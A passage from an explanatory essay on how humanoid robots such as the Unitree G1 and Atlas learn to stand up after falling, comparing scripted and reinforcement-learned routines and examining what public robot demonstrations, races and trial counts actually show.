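where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass and v is its speed. Suppose that a robot has just lifted its seat off the floor, with its centre of mass 0.4 metres up and 0.1 metres behind its heels, and that its feet are 0.2 metres long. The square root comes to about 0.2 seconds. The capture point will be somewhere under the feet if the robot is moving forward at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. If it is slower than that it will sit down again, and if it is faster it will topple over its toes unless it takes a step. A real robot gains height as it rises, so these figures are only approximate.

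Atkeson and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a fall. The position of the centre of mass usually predicted a fall too late because it leaves out speed. A version of the capture point that also accounted for outside forces worked better, and their robot avoided several falls by using it.

A robot getting up has to control its rotation as well as its forward speed. Huang and colleagues list precise control of angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of ordinary momentum, among the reasons standing up is hard to learn. Swinging an arm or a leg one way tends to turn the rest of the body the other way, so the upper and lower halves have to work together. A robot that gets this wrong may be badly damaged. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) mention bent joints, cracked housings and long repairs as possible results when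 a G1 topples. They add that how a robot falls affects how it can get up, because the fall determines its starting posture.

### How getting up differs from walking

Reinforcement learning had already produced humanoids that walked well when He and colleagues began working on getting up from the floor. They first tried the same methods but soon found them inadequate for three reasons.

In walking, the left and right feet take turns on the ground, and engineers can build that alternation into the controller. Getting up has no repeating pattern, so the policy also has to learn the order in which hands, knees and feet touch the floor.

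A walking robot also normally touches the ground only with its feet. Engineers can therefore save computing time by freezing the upper body, describing its shape only roughly and simulating in larger time steps. None of these shortcuts suits a robot that may push off with its elbows or its back. He and colleagues trained one version of their policy on a simplified body shape. In simulation, the robot got up from its back in 94% of attempts, even when they tested the policy on the full shape, but on a real, flat floor it failed in all five trials. They believe the real robot touched the ground in ways that had not occurred in training.

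Their remaining reason is that getting up gives less immediate feedback than walking. A policy that is learning to walk at a set speed gets a useful score within a few dozen simulation steps, because the robot is either moving forward or it isn't. A robot that is getting up may have to tilt its trunk down for seconds before tilting it up. Leaning forward helps meet the balance condition by bringing the weight over the feet, but it also lowers the head. If the reward depends mainly on head height, the policy loses reward by leaning forward and may learn to sit upright instead of standing.

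This last difficulty comes more from trial-and-error learning than from standing up itself. An engineer who writes the movements by hand already knows that the robot must lean forward. Getting up is more forgiving than walking in one way, because the robot starts in a position it can't fall from. If something goes wrong early on, it can often lie down and start again, while a robot that loses its balance mid-stride has very little time to recover.

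### Why Atlas gets up so strangely

Boston Dynamics introduced the electric Atlas with a video of it lying face down. Live Science's *Watch Boston Dynamics' newest Atlas robot wake up in the creepiest way* describes how the robot bent its legs backwards beyond its hips and then rose on hip joints that, unlike human hips, can rotate all the way round.

An engineer from the company later explained the motion in a video, which heise reported on in December 2025. Without a whole-body sense of touch, Atlas could kick its own arm.

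Atlas therefore starts by moving its limbs out of the way and closing its fingers into fists to protect them. It then brings its feet round from behind and places them on either side of its upper body. This path keeps the feet from bumping into anything and allows their sensors to give exact readings for the rise. Atlas then gets its weight over its feet as quickly as possible, which compensates for the missing sense of touch and saves energy. If the readings look wrong, for example because the robot is moving when it should be still, it can abandon the attempt and lie straight back down.

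This way of getting up seems to have other mechanical advantages that heise doesn't mention. With a foot on each side of the trunk, the robot's centre of mass probably starts close to the new support area, so the robot can skip kneeling and most of the weight shift. Rising quickly also shortens the time that sharply bent joints have to carry the greatest torque.

A poor sense of touch can't be the whole explanation. The G1 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues had no whole-body sense of touch either, yet it stood up in a more human way, by righting its body, kneeling and rising. Weight is part of the difference, since heise notes that getting up safely and efficiently is easier for smaller and lighter robots such as the G1. The hips must also contribute, because a robot whose legs can't bend backwards past its trunk couldn't use Atlas's method. Atlas's motion makes sense for a heavy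 machine with unusual joints, though it looks like showmanship to someone who compares it with a human body.

### A fixed sequence and its limits

The getting-up routine that Unitree supplies with the G1 is a good example of what engineers can do by hand. He and colleagues describe three phases:

- **Phase 0** brings the robot into a standard position on its back.
- **Phase 1** props up the trunk and slides it forward with the hands, then bends the legs into a squat.
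- **Phase 2** uses the waist to tilt the trunk upright, and the robot stands up from the squat.

The routine takes nearly 11 seconds and works on firm, flat concrete. Because the robot pushes with its hands, much of the load falls on its arm motors, which have less than a third of the leg motors' torque. When He and colleagues measured the arm motors' temperature, they found that the motors heated up considerably.

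The routine starts to fail on rougher ground. The robot's arms can get stuck between the bumps on bricks and stone tiles. It can't squat or lift itself up on a grassy slope, becomes unsteady on soft ground, and slips on snow.

These failures happen because a fixed sequence lists joint positions in order, without checking whether each movement had its intended effect. If a hand catches on the edge of a tile, the sequence still moves on to the next target. The spring-like routine that drives the motors then pushes harder, which may turn the trunk instead of sliding it forward. Phase 2 then starts even though the robot hasn't reached the squat it is supposed to start from.

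There are too many starting postures for engineers to write a sequence for each one. If each of 23 joints could be in just three positions (bent, half bent or straight), there would be 3²³ combinations, or about 94 billion. Many of these are impossible or practically identical, but far too many remain. Phase 0 is a sensible answer because it turns many postures into one, but it depends on the limbs being free to move and can't turn over a robot lying on its front.

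The later phases would make turning over difficult in any case. In phases 1 and 2 the left and right sides make mirror-image movements, so the engineers have to specify only half as many, but someone who rolls over pushes mainly with one side. He et al. tested this restriction in simulation by forcing a learned policy to move symmetrically. It rolled from front to back successfully in 76% of attempts, against 94% for their full method, which encouraged symmetry without requiring it. Learned policies have also outperformed the factory routine on the real G1, though they too fail on some types of ground.

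### Falls in the laboratory and in the field

Human-size robots have been getting up for more than twenty years. Kanehiro, Kaneko and colleagues (2003), in *The First Humanoid Robot that has the Same Size as a Human*, presented a robot that could lie down and get up again. Six weeks later, members of the same Japanese group presented one that could also fall over safely, in *The First Human-Size Humanoid that can Fall Over Safely and Stand-up Again* (Fujiwara, Kanehiro and colleagues, 2003). According to He and colleagues, the group's work belongs with methods that store a set of postures between lying and standing and move the robot from one to the next. These researchers doubt that such methods can cope with the unpredictable postures that a robot ends up in on difficult terrain.

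The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge provided terrain of that kind. The official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov et al., 2018), lists eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. The organisers degraded the connection between the robots and their remote operators to make the robots do more on their own.

People had to help after 25 of the 26 falls, but some of those robots may never have tried to get up. The rules allowed people to hoist a fallen robot back onto its feet with a gantry, and many teams may have preferred that to risking an expensive machine. Some of the robots that fell also had wheels or tracks. Atkeson and colleagues report more specifically that most of the humanoids fell and "no biped that fell got back up". The 2003 experiments had shown that a human-size robot could get up in a laboratory,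 but twelve years later the two-legged robots that needed this ability in the field still lacked it.

CHIMP, a robot from Carnegie Mellon University with tracks on its limbs, did get up without anyone touching it. IEEE Spectrum reported that it had fallen sideways against a door frame, which the team had not prepared for. Its automatic getting-up routine could not work at that angle, so the operators in effect did the job of the G1's phase 0, moving CHIMP's limbs by remote control until it flopped onto its belly. The routine then took over.

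Another team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, did well by staying upright. The team, which included Atkeson, decided not to hurry, and its Atlas finished one run only about 30 seconds inside the one-hour limit. According to *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, it was the only team to attempt every task without a fall or a human rescue. Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Kawasaki Heavy Industries later took the opposite approach with RHP2, a life-size humanoid that IEEE Spectrum described as having an armoured structure so that it can fall over and get up again.

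Most people who know of the contest probably remember the falls. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of them drew 1.4 million views in its first month, and Atkeson and colleagues complained that the public had learned little except that robots are slow and fall over. When they asked the teams what had gone wrong, the teams described causes that no viewer could have seen. One robot fell coming off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was wrong by four centimetres. Another fell on the stairs, partly because of a software bug that extensive testing had missed.

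## How robots are trained to stand up

The G1's factory routine fails on bricks and slopes because it plays back the same movements whatever happens to the robot. A trained policy computes each movement from the latest sensor readings, so the robot can adjust if its hand catches on a tile. Engineers design the training that produces these movements instead of writing them out by hand.

Two methods from 2025, HoST (Huang and colleagues) and HumanUP (He and colleagues), show what that design involves. Both groups used the G1, published their scoring rules and tested their policies on a real robot.

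### What the policy receives and what it commands

The HoST policy receives 75 numbers fifty times a second. Three give how fast the robot's body is rotating, two give its tilt, and 46 give the positions and speeds of the 23 joints. Another 23 are the policy's previous commands, and the last is the current limit on how far it can move a joint's target. None of these numbers describes the floor or the robot's height above it.

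The policy also receives the readings from the previous five steps, for a total of 450 numbers covering the last tenth of a second. This history partly makes up for the missing sense of touch. If the policy has commanded an elbow to straighten and the elbow hasn't moved, the arm is probably pressing against something.

For each joint, the policy then produces a number between −1 and 1, which sets the joint's target:

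target position = current position + β × output

Here β limits how far a joint's target can be from its current position. Positions are in radians, so a β of 1 allows up to 57 degrees and a β of 0.25 allows up to 14.

The limit also restrains the motors, because the spring-like routine that drives them multiplies the distance to the target by a stiffness, K<sub>p</sub>, which Huang and colleagues set at 200 for the knees in simulation. With β at 1, the spring term can command up to 200 newton-metres at a knee, more than twice what the G1's leg motors can supply. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces that maximum to 50, still well above the 29 that each knee needed in the squatting example.

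### Turning a good rise into numbers

HoST's reward has 27 terms, which the researchers sorted into four groups:

| Group | Terms | Group weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2 | 2.5 | Get the head up to 1 metre |
| Style | 10 | 1 | Don't spread the feet too far apart |
| Regularisation | 9 | 0.1 | Avoid jerky joint movements |
| After standing up | 6 | 1 | Keep the body still and upright |

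The head-height term pays out gradually. If the head is d metres below the 1-metre target, the term is worth

0.1<sup>d²</sup>

so a head on the floor earns 0.1, a head half a metre up earns about 0.56, and a head at 1 metre or higher earns the full 1. The simulator knows the height exactly. The real robot can't measure it, but doesn't need to, because the reward matters only during training.

Some terms apply only during part of the rise. Huang and colleagues divided it into three stages by the height of the robot's base, roughly its hips: righting the body below 0.45 metres, rising from 0.45 to 0.65 metres, and standing above that. The term for upright shins, for example, applies from 0.45 metres, and the six terms in the last group apply from 0.65.

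Each term also has a weight that someone had to choose. The penalty for bending a knee too far is 0.25 points on flat ground, but 10 for a robot starting on a platform, against a wall or on a slope. Pushing too hard sideways with a foot carries no penalty on flat ground and a 25-point penalty on the other three terrains. HoST is a method for training several controllers, because each of the four terrains needs a separate policy.

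The training algorithm makes a movement more likely if it led to more reward than usual from the same position. A second neural network, the critic, estimates what is usual, and the difference between the result and this estimate is the movement's advantage. A single critic would have to make one estimate for goals that pull against each other, such as getting up and moving gently. HoST therefore has one critic for each group of terms and combines their results:

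advantage = Σ w<sub>i</sub> × (A<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>

A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage for group i, w<sub>i</sub> is the group's weight, and μ<sub>i</sub> and σ<sub>i</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of that group's advantages in the current batch of practice.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops a group with large numbers from dominating the total. Suppose a movement has a task advantage of 0.1 and a regularisation advantage of −5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 and means of zero. Without the division, the weighted total is 2.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.25, so the algorithm would discourage a movement that helps the robot up. With the division, the total is 2.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.45, so the algorithm would encourage it.

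With a single critic, the simulated robot never stood up on any of the four terrains, but with four critics it succeeded in between 94% and 99.8% of attempts, depending on the terrain. The result shows how easily a plausible design can produce a robot that stays on the floor. It doesn't prove that standing up requires four critics, because Huang and colleagues gave the single critic the same scoring rules, and it might have done better with weights adjusted to suit it.

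### Temporary help

Good scoring rules don't help if the robot never does anything worth rewarding. A policy that starts with random movements is very unlikely to get from lying down to a stable kneel by chance. Huang and colleagues had the simulator pull the robot upwards, an idea they took from infants, who learn to stand by holding on to something or someone.

The pull starts at 200 newtons, which supports nearly three-fifths of the G1's weight of about 343 newtons. It acts only when the trunk is close to vertical, so the robot still has to sit up by itself. Once the robot can finish an attempt with its head high enough, the pull falls by 20 newtons, and it keeps falling in these steps until the robot gets up without help.

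When the HoST researchers trained the robot without the pull, it failed every time on the ground, wall and slope. It still learned to rise from the platform, which already supports the trunk, so the robot avoids the hardest part of the search. In simulation, He and colleagues similarly found that HumanUP trained about four times as fast when the robot started sitting on stairs or leaning against a wall. The HoST researchers also tried replacing the pull with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the robot still never stood up from the wall or the slope.

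The limit on movement, β, also changes during training. It starts at 1, which lets the policy try large and violent movements, and shrinks in steps of 0.02 to 0.25 as the robot improves. Without any limit, the robot learned to stand up, but on flat ground its joint movements scored more than three times worse for smoothness. A limit of 0.25 from the beginning prevented violent movements but made the robot move less naturally, because the policy had less freedom to explore.

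### From the simulator to the real G1

To prepare the policy for a real robot, Huang and colleagues randomised twelve properties of the simulation. They made the trunk up to 2 kilograms lighter or 5 kilograms heavier, varied friction from low to high, and delayed commands by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for the policy to issue five more. They also shifted the base's centre of mass by up to 12 centimetres horizontally, which proved particularly important for transfer to the real robot.

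A neural network can respond to a tiny change in its sensor readings with a large change in its commands, which makes the joints shake. Randomisation doesn't fix this, so HoST also uses smoothing, which penalises the network during training for giving very different commands in nearly identical situations.

On the real G1, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, five on each of four terrains. Without smoothing, it succeeded in 11: five on flat ground, four against the wall, two on the platform and none on the slope. The robot shook on all four terrains without smoothing, but anyone who counted only successes on flat ground would have missed the problem.

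The researchers also had to adjust the real robot by hand. Its joints moved at different speeds from the simulated ones, which suggested that the motors were producing less torque than the simulator predicted. The researchers therefore raised the stiffness of the hips from 150 to 200 (33%) and that of the knees from 200 to 275 (38%). They had varied the stiffness by only 15% in either direction during training, so both increases were well outside the range used in training.

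With that adjustment, the robot stood up in all three trials with each load of up to 10 kilograms, and in two of three with 12. It also got up from grass, from stone roads and from leaning against a tree, none of which had been part of its training. But the policy used no camera images, and some outdoor attempts failed because the robot bumped into its surroundings as it got up from a seat.

Turning the robot over took more design work. To train it from a face-down start, Huang and colleagues set stricter limits on the hips, changed the weights of the reward groups and replaced the reward term for upright shins with one for the thighs. Training on face-up and face-down starts together made the policy worse.

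### Finding a movement first and slowing it down later

He and colleagues dealt with violent movements differently. They first let the simulated robot find any way of getting up, then made the movement gentle enough for a real machine.

The discovery stage makes the problem as easy as possible. The robot starts either on its back in one standard posture or, to speed up learning, already standing. The floor is flat, the simulator uses a simplified version of the robot's body, and rough movements are penalised only lightly. Even so, the reward has 23 terms, several of which reward progress, such as raising the body a little higher than a moment ago or pressing harder on the feet. The simulated robot learns to stand up in under a second, which no real G1 could do safely.

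The researchers then stretch this movement to eight seconds and train a second policy to imitate it. Moving at an eighth of the speed cuts the energy of motion to a sixty-fourth. The basic penalty for using torque, the turning force at the joints, is also 5,000 times as heavy as during discovery. A rise that relied entirely on momentum would fail at this speed. He and colleagues acknowledge that a discovered movement could be incompatible with the stricter rules, although they did not run into this.

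A robot has to lean forward, and lose height, before it can stand. Imitation solves this problem because the recorded movement includes the lean, so the policy is rewarded for leaning at the right moment.

During imitation, the simulator uses the robot's full body shape, rough and sloping ground, and thousands of starting postures. To create these postures, the researchers gave simulated robots random joint angles, dropped them from half a metre and let them settle for ten seconds. They collected 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down postures and kept half of each for testing.

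The finished policy got the robot standing in 95% of simulated attempts from the face-up test postures. A policy trained from only one posture succeeded in 65%, and the discovery policy alone in 25%. When the researchers applied all the rules at once, without a separate discovery stage, the robot never learned to get up.

A method designed for animated characters had a 93% success rate in simulation, but He and colleagues judged it unsafe to try on hardware. It used about seven times as much energy as HumanUP, and the robot kept jumping after it had stood up.

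The policy trained on simplified body shapes was more misleading. It never got the real robot up, but in simulation its movements looked smooth and safe, and its success rate was within two percentage points of the full method's. The simulated score did not reveal the problem because the simulator used the same simplified shapes, which misrepresented where the body touches the floor. He and colleagues found the mistake only when they ran the policy on the robot.

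On six real surfaces, ranging from concrete to snow, the full method got the robot up in 78.3% of attempts, against 41.7% for the factory routine. It took about 6 seconds, while the factory routine took nearly 11. These times are comparable because both methods ran on the same model of robot in the same experiments. The arm motors also heated up much less, since the learned movement puts more of the load on the stronger leg motors. The policy learned to favour the legs without explicit instruction, because training heavily penalised torque and set strict torque limits, and rising this way incurred a smaller penalty.

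Another HumanUP policy rolled the robot from its front onto its back in 98.3% of attempts. The factory routine cannot do this. But the robot sometimes placed its feet badly and fell on grass slopes, and sometimes slipped on snow. It also occasionally raised a hand for balance in a way that people don't.

### Years of practice for a small network

He and colleagues put the discovery stage at about five billion simulation steps. How much robot time this represents depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one command from the policy, at 50 commands a second, the total is 100 million seconds, or 3.2 years. If a step is one update of the simulator's physics, which ran 1,000 times a second, the total is 58 days. The longer estimate is more likely, because the researchers call them "sampling steps" and a training algorithm normally takes one sample per command.

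The 4,096 simulated robots practised in parallel, so each needed only 6.8 hours of practice on the longer estimate, or 20 minutes on the shorter one. HoST also uses 4,096 robots and collects one second of practice from each before every policy update, which adds up to 68 minutes.

All this practice leaves behind a very small program. HoST's policy takes in 450 numbers, passes them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and puts out 23. The number of connections is therefore

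450 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 23 = 397,184

and adding one adjustable offset for each unit and output gives about 398,000 parameters. At four bytes each they would take up 1.6 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. Running the network 50 times a second takes about 20 million multiplications a second, which is a light load for the small computer on board the robot.

If HoST's four critics each take the same 450 numbers as input, together they have about 1.45 million parameters, more than three times as many as the policy. The real robot doesn't need the critics, the 27 scoring terms, the upward pull or the simulated platforms.

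The policy network is also small. It can store a good reflex for getting up, but not much knowledge of the world, and its training didn't provide any.

### New floors and other people's robots

Later work has tested these methods outside the conditions their designers chose. Xu and colleagues trained a single policy to break a fall and then get up. They took a few key poses from each of five videos of people falling and recovering, used reinforcement learning to fill in the movement between the poses, and combined the resulting skills in one larger network. Three of their 14 reward terms penalise hard impacts. They also spliced early moments of a fall to later moments of the recovery, so that a robot that has only stumbled can regain its balance instead of completing the fall.

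In simulation under the same conditions, HoST did slightly better than the new policy on flat ground, succeeding in 99% of attempts and taking 1.75 seconds, compared with 96% and 2.47 seconds. On uneven ground, HoST's success rate fell to 23%, while the new policy, which had trained on that kind of ground, succeeded in 93% of attempts. The times are for simulated robots, so they should not be compared with HumanUP's 6 seconds on a real one.

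Xu and colleagues then tried HoST on their own G1. It stood up in one of ten trials on a flat mat and in none of ten on a slippery surface. The robot's legs often crossed as it rose, and it collapsed soon after getting upright. Their own policy succeeded in all ten trials on the mat and eight of ten on the slippery surface. The factory routine succeeded in ten and seven.

These researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, and they had less practice with HoST than its designers did. But the factory routine succeeded ten times on the mat, so neither the robot nor the floor made standing up impossible. The retest doesn't explain why HoST failed. It could have been a different starting posture, a softer floor, or a setting such as the joint stiffness that HoST's designers had adjusted by hand for their own robot. Whatever the cause, downloading the published code wasn't enough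 to reproduce the behaviour in another laboratory.

*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses images from a depth camera on the G1's head to take account of stairs, stones and gaps. In simulation on a mixture of terrains that included stairs, this new policy succeeded in 91% of attempts, the earlier policy by Xu and colleagues in 35%, and HoST in 17%. The comparison favours the new policy, which was trained on all these kinds of terrain. Still, the earlier policy's drop from 93% to 35% shows how much a success rate depends on which terrain the testers choose.

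Without its camera, the new policy succeeded 74% of the time. Azulay and colleagues also found that, without the camera, the real robot sometimes stood up after hitting its upper body in a way that could cause damage. These recoveries would count the same as clean ones in a simple tally of successes.

Other projects have taken getting up into cramped spaces, as in the *ROOF* trials, or combined it with walking and running, as in ReLoco.

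Some of the newest results exist only in simulation. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) trained a simulated G1 to stay on its feet after a push. With a 150-newton push, it succeeded in 93.5% of attempts under normal conditions and in 75.5% when its upper body was a quarter heavier. When Liu combined the extra mass with a slippery floor and delayed commands, success rose to 99%. Liu argues that several disturbances together give the policy more evidence about what has changed. That may be right, but it is odd that adding disturbances made balancing easier, and trials on a real robot could help check the explanation.

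Transferring a skill to a different robot is harder still. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained one policy for seven small humanoids between 0.48 and 0.81 metres tall, again in simulation. A policy trained on a well-chosen set of four robots got a fifth, unseen robot to stand up in 86% of attempts. But when Spraggett left out each of the seven robots in turn and trained on the other six, the success rate on the omitted robot was between 17% and 42% in six of the seven cases.

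The NUGUS robot did not learn to get up reliably when trained alone, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts with a policy trained on several robots. So some of what a policy learns about getting up applies to different bodies. To share a policy between the robots, however, Spraggett had to rotate the elbows of one robot model, correct the starting angles of two others and restrict the policy to the joints that all seven have in common.

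### Whether learning removes the engineering

Someone could object that training has removed the hidden engineering. Nobody specified which hand the G1 should put down first. Spraggett trained each policy in about an hour and a half on one desktop computer, using only five reward terms, and Liu's training took about two hours. On this view, people who think standing up is simple are no longer mistaken, because it has become a routine job for a computer.

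With learning, engineers no longer have to write a movement for every posture, which was the impossible part of the old approach. HumanUP copes with 10,000 face-up test postures that nobody examined one by one. It also learned a way to use the legs that the factory routine's designers had not used. Researchers can also share simulators. Huang, He, Xu and Azulay and their colleagues all used Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics card, so none of them had to write the physics from scratch.

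Sharing of this kind lowers the cost of each new skill even if the total amount of engineering stays the same. In rough terms,

cost per skill = shared cost / number of skills + cost specific to the skill

Many projects can share the simulator and the training algorithm, so the engineering effort per project falls as more people use them. The argument about hidden engineering therefore depends mainly on the work that somebody has to redo for the next posture, floor or robot.

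That work is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues moved HoST to two larger Unitree robots, the H1 and H1-2, they changed the strength of the pull, the heights that separate the stages, the target postures, the motor settings, and the policy's inputs and outputs. On the real machines they again had to make the hips and knees stiffer than in simulation, this time by 50%. They describe the changes as minor tuning, which is probably fair compared with designing a new getting-up routine, but making them still takes someone who understands the method.

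Human demonstrations can replace some of the scoring rules, but using them takes extra work. Xu and colleagues needed about half as many reward terms as HoST, but they had to record people falling over, convert the videos into movements that a G1's body can make, and spend around 40 hours of computing on the network that combined the skills. Azulay and colleagues used nine recordings and still had 20 reward terms. Spraggett's five terms are a clearer reduction, although nobody yet knows whether they would be enough to keep a real 35-kilogram robot from damaging itself as it moves.

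Published training times leave out most of this work, and without records of researchers' hours it is impossible to say how much labour machine learning has saved overall. The evidence indicates only that engineers now spend less effort on specifying movements and more on simulators, rewards, starting conditions and checks on the real machine.

Standing up also depends partly on the hardware. Huang and colleagues tested the G1 by cutting its motor torque at random moments. With the same policy, the robot stood up in all three trials when torque was cut 15% of the time, but in none of three when it was cut 20% of the time. The heavier H1 and H1-2 robots relied more on their upper bodies and worked their hips harder, and the researchers could not tell whether the remaining problems came from their method or from the machines.

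## What a robot demonstration can show

Most people see robots in demonstrations, performances that a developer arranges for an audience, live or on video. They never see a robot put through tests like the ones in which Huang and colleagues weakened their G1's motors.

A genuine demonstration shows that the hardware can do the act at least once. The motors were strong enough, the joints could reach the right positions, and something or somebody sent them the right commands. But the demonstration is only a performance in Brooks's sense. To judge the competence behind it, a viewer needs to know who controlled the robot, how many attempts it made, how much the developers prepared the scene, how much training the task took and what happens when something changes.

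### Who was in control

At an event in Burbank, California, in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Elon Musk told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. He did not mention on the webcast that people were helping to run the robots.

Tesla employees remotely oversaw many of the Optimus robots' conversations and gestures at the Cybercab event, according to *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times based on unnamed sources. The robots walked without outside control. One of the sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready.

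People almost certainly helped. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) quotes the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac, who wrote that the robots were "human assisted to some extent". The extent is less certain, because the distinction between walking and the robots' other actions is based on the unnamed sources and on what roboticists could tell by watching. One of those roboticists, Christian Hubicki, said in an interview summarised in *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) that he and others recognised teleoperation at once from the robots' upper-body movements. The robots also had different voices and answered immediately.

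According to the same summary, the legs were probably autonomous because balance takes constant small corrections and a remote operator doesn't feel the robot starting to tip. So software can control a robot's legs while a person controls its arms. A guest who sees the robot walk to the bar unaided may well assume that software also controls the arms when it pours the drinks.

The event also provides a little evidence for premise 3. Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm, said the robots had "fooled" him. Dan Ives, an analyst, wrote that a human-like robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. These are only two people's reactions, and Munster was mistaken about who controlled the robot, which is not quite the same as overestimating what else it could do.

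Viewers who know about teleoperation can also be too quick to assume it. In December 2025 an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some of them over, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. People online guessed that a remote operator was taking off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that the cause is unknown. Musk has said that AI alone controlled Optimus in other appearances, including a kung fu routine, but confirming this would require a record of who or what was sending the commands.

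### How many attempts it took

Boston Dynamics published an unusually frank account of the day it filmed two Atlas robots running, jumping and doing backflips on a parkour course. That morning a technician, Bill Washburn, gave roughly even odds that both would get through the day without a repair. In two of the first four runs, a robot fell at the vault, where it plants an arm on a waist-high beam and jumps over. On the fifth run a hose burst in one robot's leg, spraying hydraulic fluid, and the robot collapsed.

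Washburn fitted a new hose, and the robots wobbled through several more runs before the near-perfect one used in the video. At least three of the first five runs had ended in a fall. The company doesn't give the total number of runs. A success rate for the day would mean little anyway, because the engineers changed the code between runs, so the successful run used slightly different software from the failed ones.

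We can be fairly confident that the falls happened, since a company has little reason to invent them. But Boston Dynamics likes to present crashes as part of its culture, so the story isn't entirely against its interests. The team also considered the vault riskier than the backflips, which would surprise anyone judging by eye.

A little arithmetic shows how much freedom repeated attempts give a developer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

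chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns that a video might show the only success in 100 attempts. Even a robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

### How far the developers prepared the scene

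In February 2026, 24 of Unitree's G1 robots performed martial arts alongside human performers at China's televised Spring Festival Gala. They vaulted over tables, did backflips and ran between formations. The company's press release, *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), called the performance "fully autonomous", and Understanding AI agrees that nobody was teleoperating the robots. Autonomy here means that the robots kept their balance and corrected their positions themselves, while performing a routine in which people had decided every move in advance.

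Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in an interview (Cheng, *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*) that preparation began in November, about three months before the show, and that choosing the moves, arranging the story and fine-tuning the actions took the most time. CGTN's *Secrets behind technology feats* (2026) reports that the team matched the robots' movements to the music and the human performers to within a tenth of a second. For one stunt, in which robots somersaulted two to three metres above the stage, the team ran hundreds of millions of simulated tests and then made adjustments on the real machines. Custom-built launchers threw the robots into the air, so a viewer who didn't notice them would have overestimated what the robots' legs could do.

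At one point a robot fell over and stood up again. Television viewers could not have told whether the fall was an accident. When asked, Wang said it was part of the storyline, because the robots were imitating drunken boxing. An accidental fall would have been better evidence of competence, because the robot would have had to get up from whatever posture it landed in. With a scripted fall, engineers can choose the posture and rehearse the recovery.

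Some of the robots' movements were unscripted. Each robot drifted slightly during vigorous moves, so Unitree combined readings from its body and a laser scanner to bring it back into place. This account comes from the company, and CGTN belongs to the broadcaster that staged the show. The admission that the fall was scripted is easier to trust than the long list of world firsts, because it makes the performance less impressive.

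Wang argues that martial arts make robots more stable and so prepare them for useful work. That is reasonable as far as balance goes, and engineers could reuse the software that lets the robots run at up to four metres a second. But he also said that a robot works well in the environment it was programmed for, but every home is different and Unitree cannot write a program for each. He added that car factories hadn't adopted humanoids on a large scale because people were still more efficient in many cases.

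### What a race measures

Public competitions make it harder for developers to hide their failures. The robot sprint at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games is the best established of these four cases. Understanding AI reported a time of 8.86 seconds for Tiangong Ultra, but the same model won the final the next day in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives the same winning time. The human record is Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, set in Berlin in 2009, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

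The robot's speed is therefore not in serious doubt, but how much it did autonomously is less clear. Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing* notes that Reuters' report on the semi-final did not specify how autonomous the robot was, how it was controlled or how the run was timed. Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, told SBS that more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, but that figure does not show whether the sprint was one of them.

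A sprint time also measures only how soon a runner reaches the finish line. Several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier just beyond it. Sparks flew, staff sprayed some of the machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the speed a significant milestone but thought it more important to ask whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

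It would be easy to conclude from the crash that the robots cannot brake. SBS reports that the organisers had placed the mat several metres after the finish, and stopping within a distance d from a speed v requires a deceleration of

v² / 2d

The winner averaged 11.6 metres per second. Stopping from that speed within five metres would take a deceleration of about 13.4 metres per second squared, or 1.4 times the acceleration of gravity. A human sprinter would probably have hit the mat too. The race didn't test whether Tiangong Ultra could stop if it had enough room.

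### What a run of successes proves

A published series of trials is better evidence than a clip, because it includes the failures. But even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a robot fails each trial with probability f, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence:

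f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

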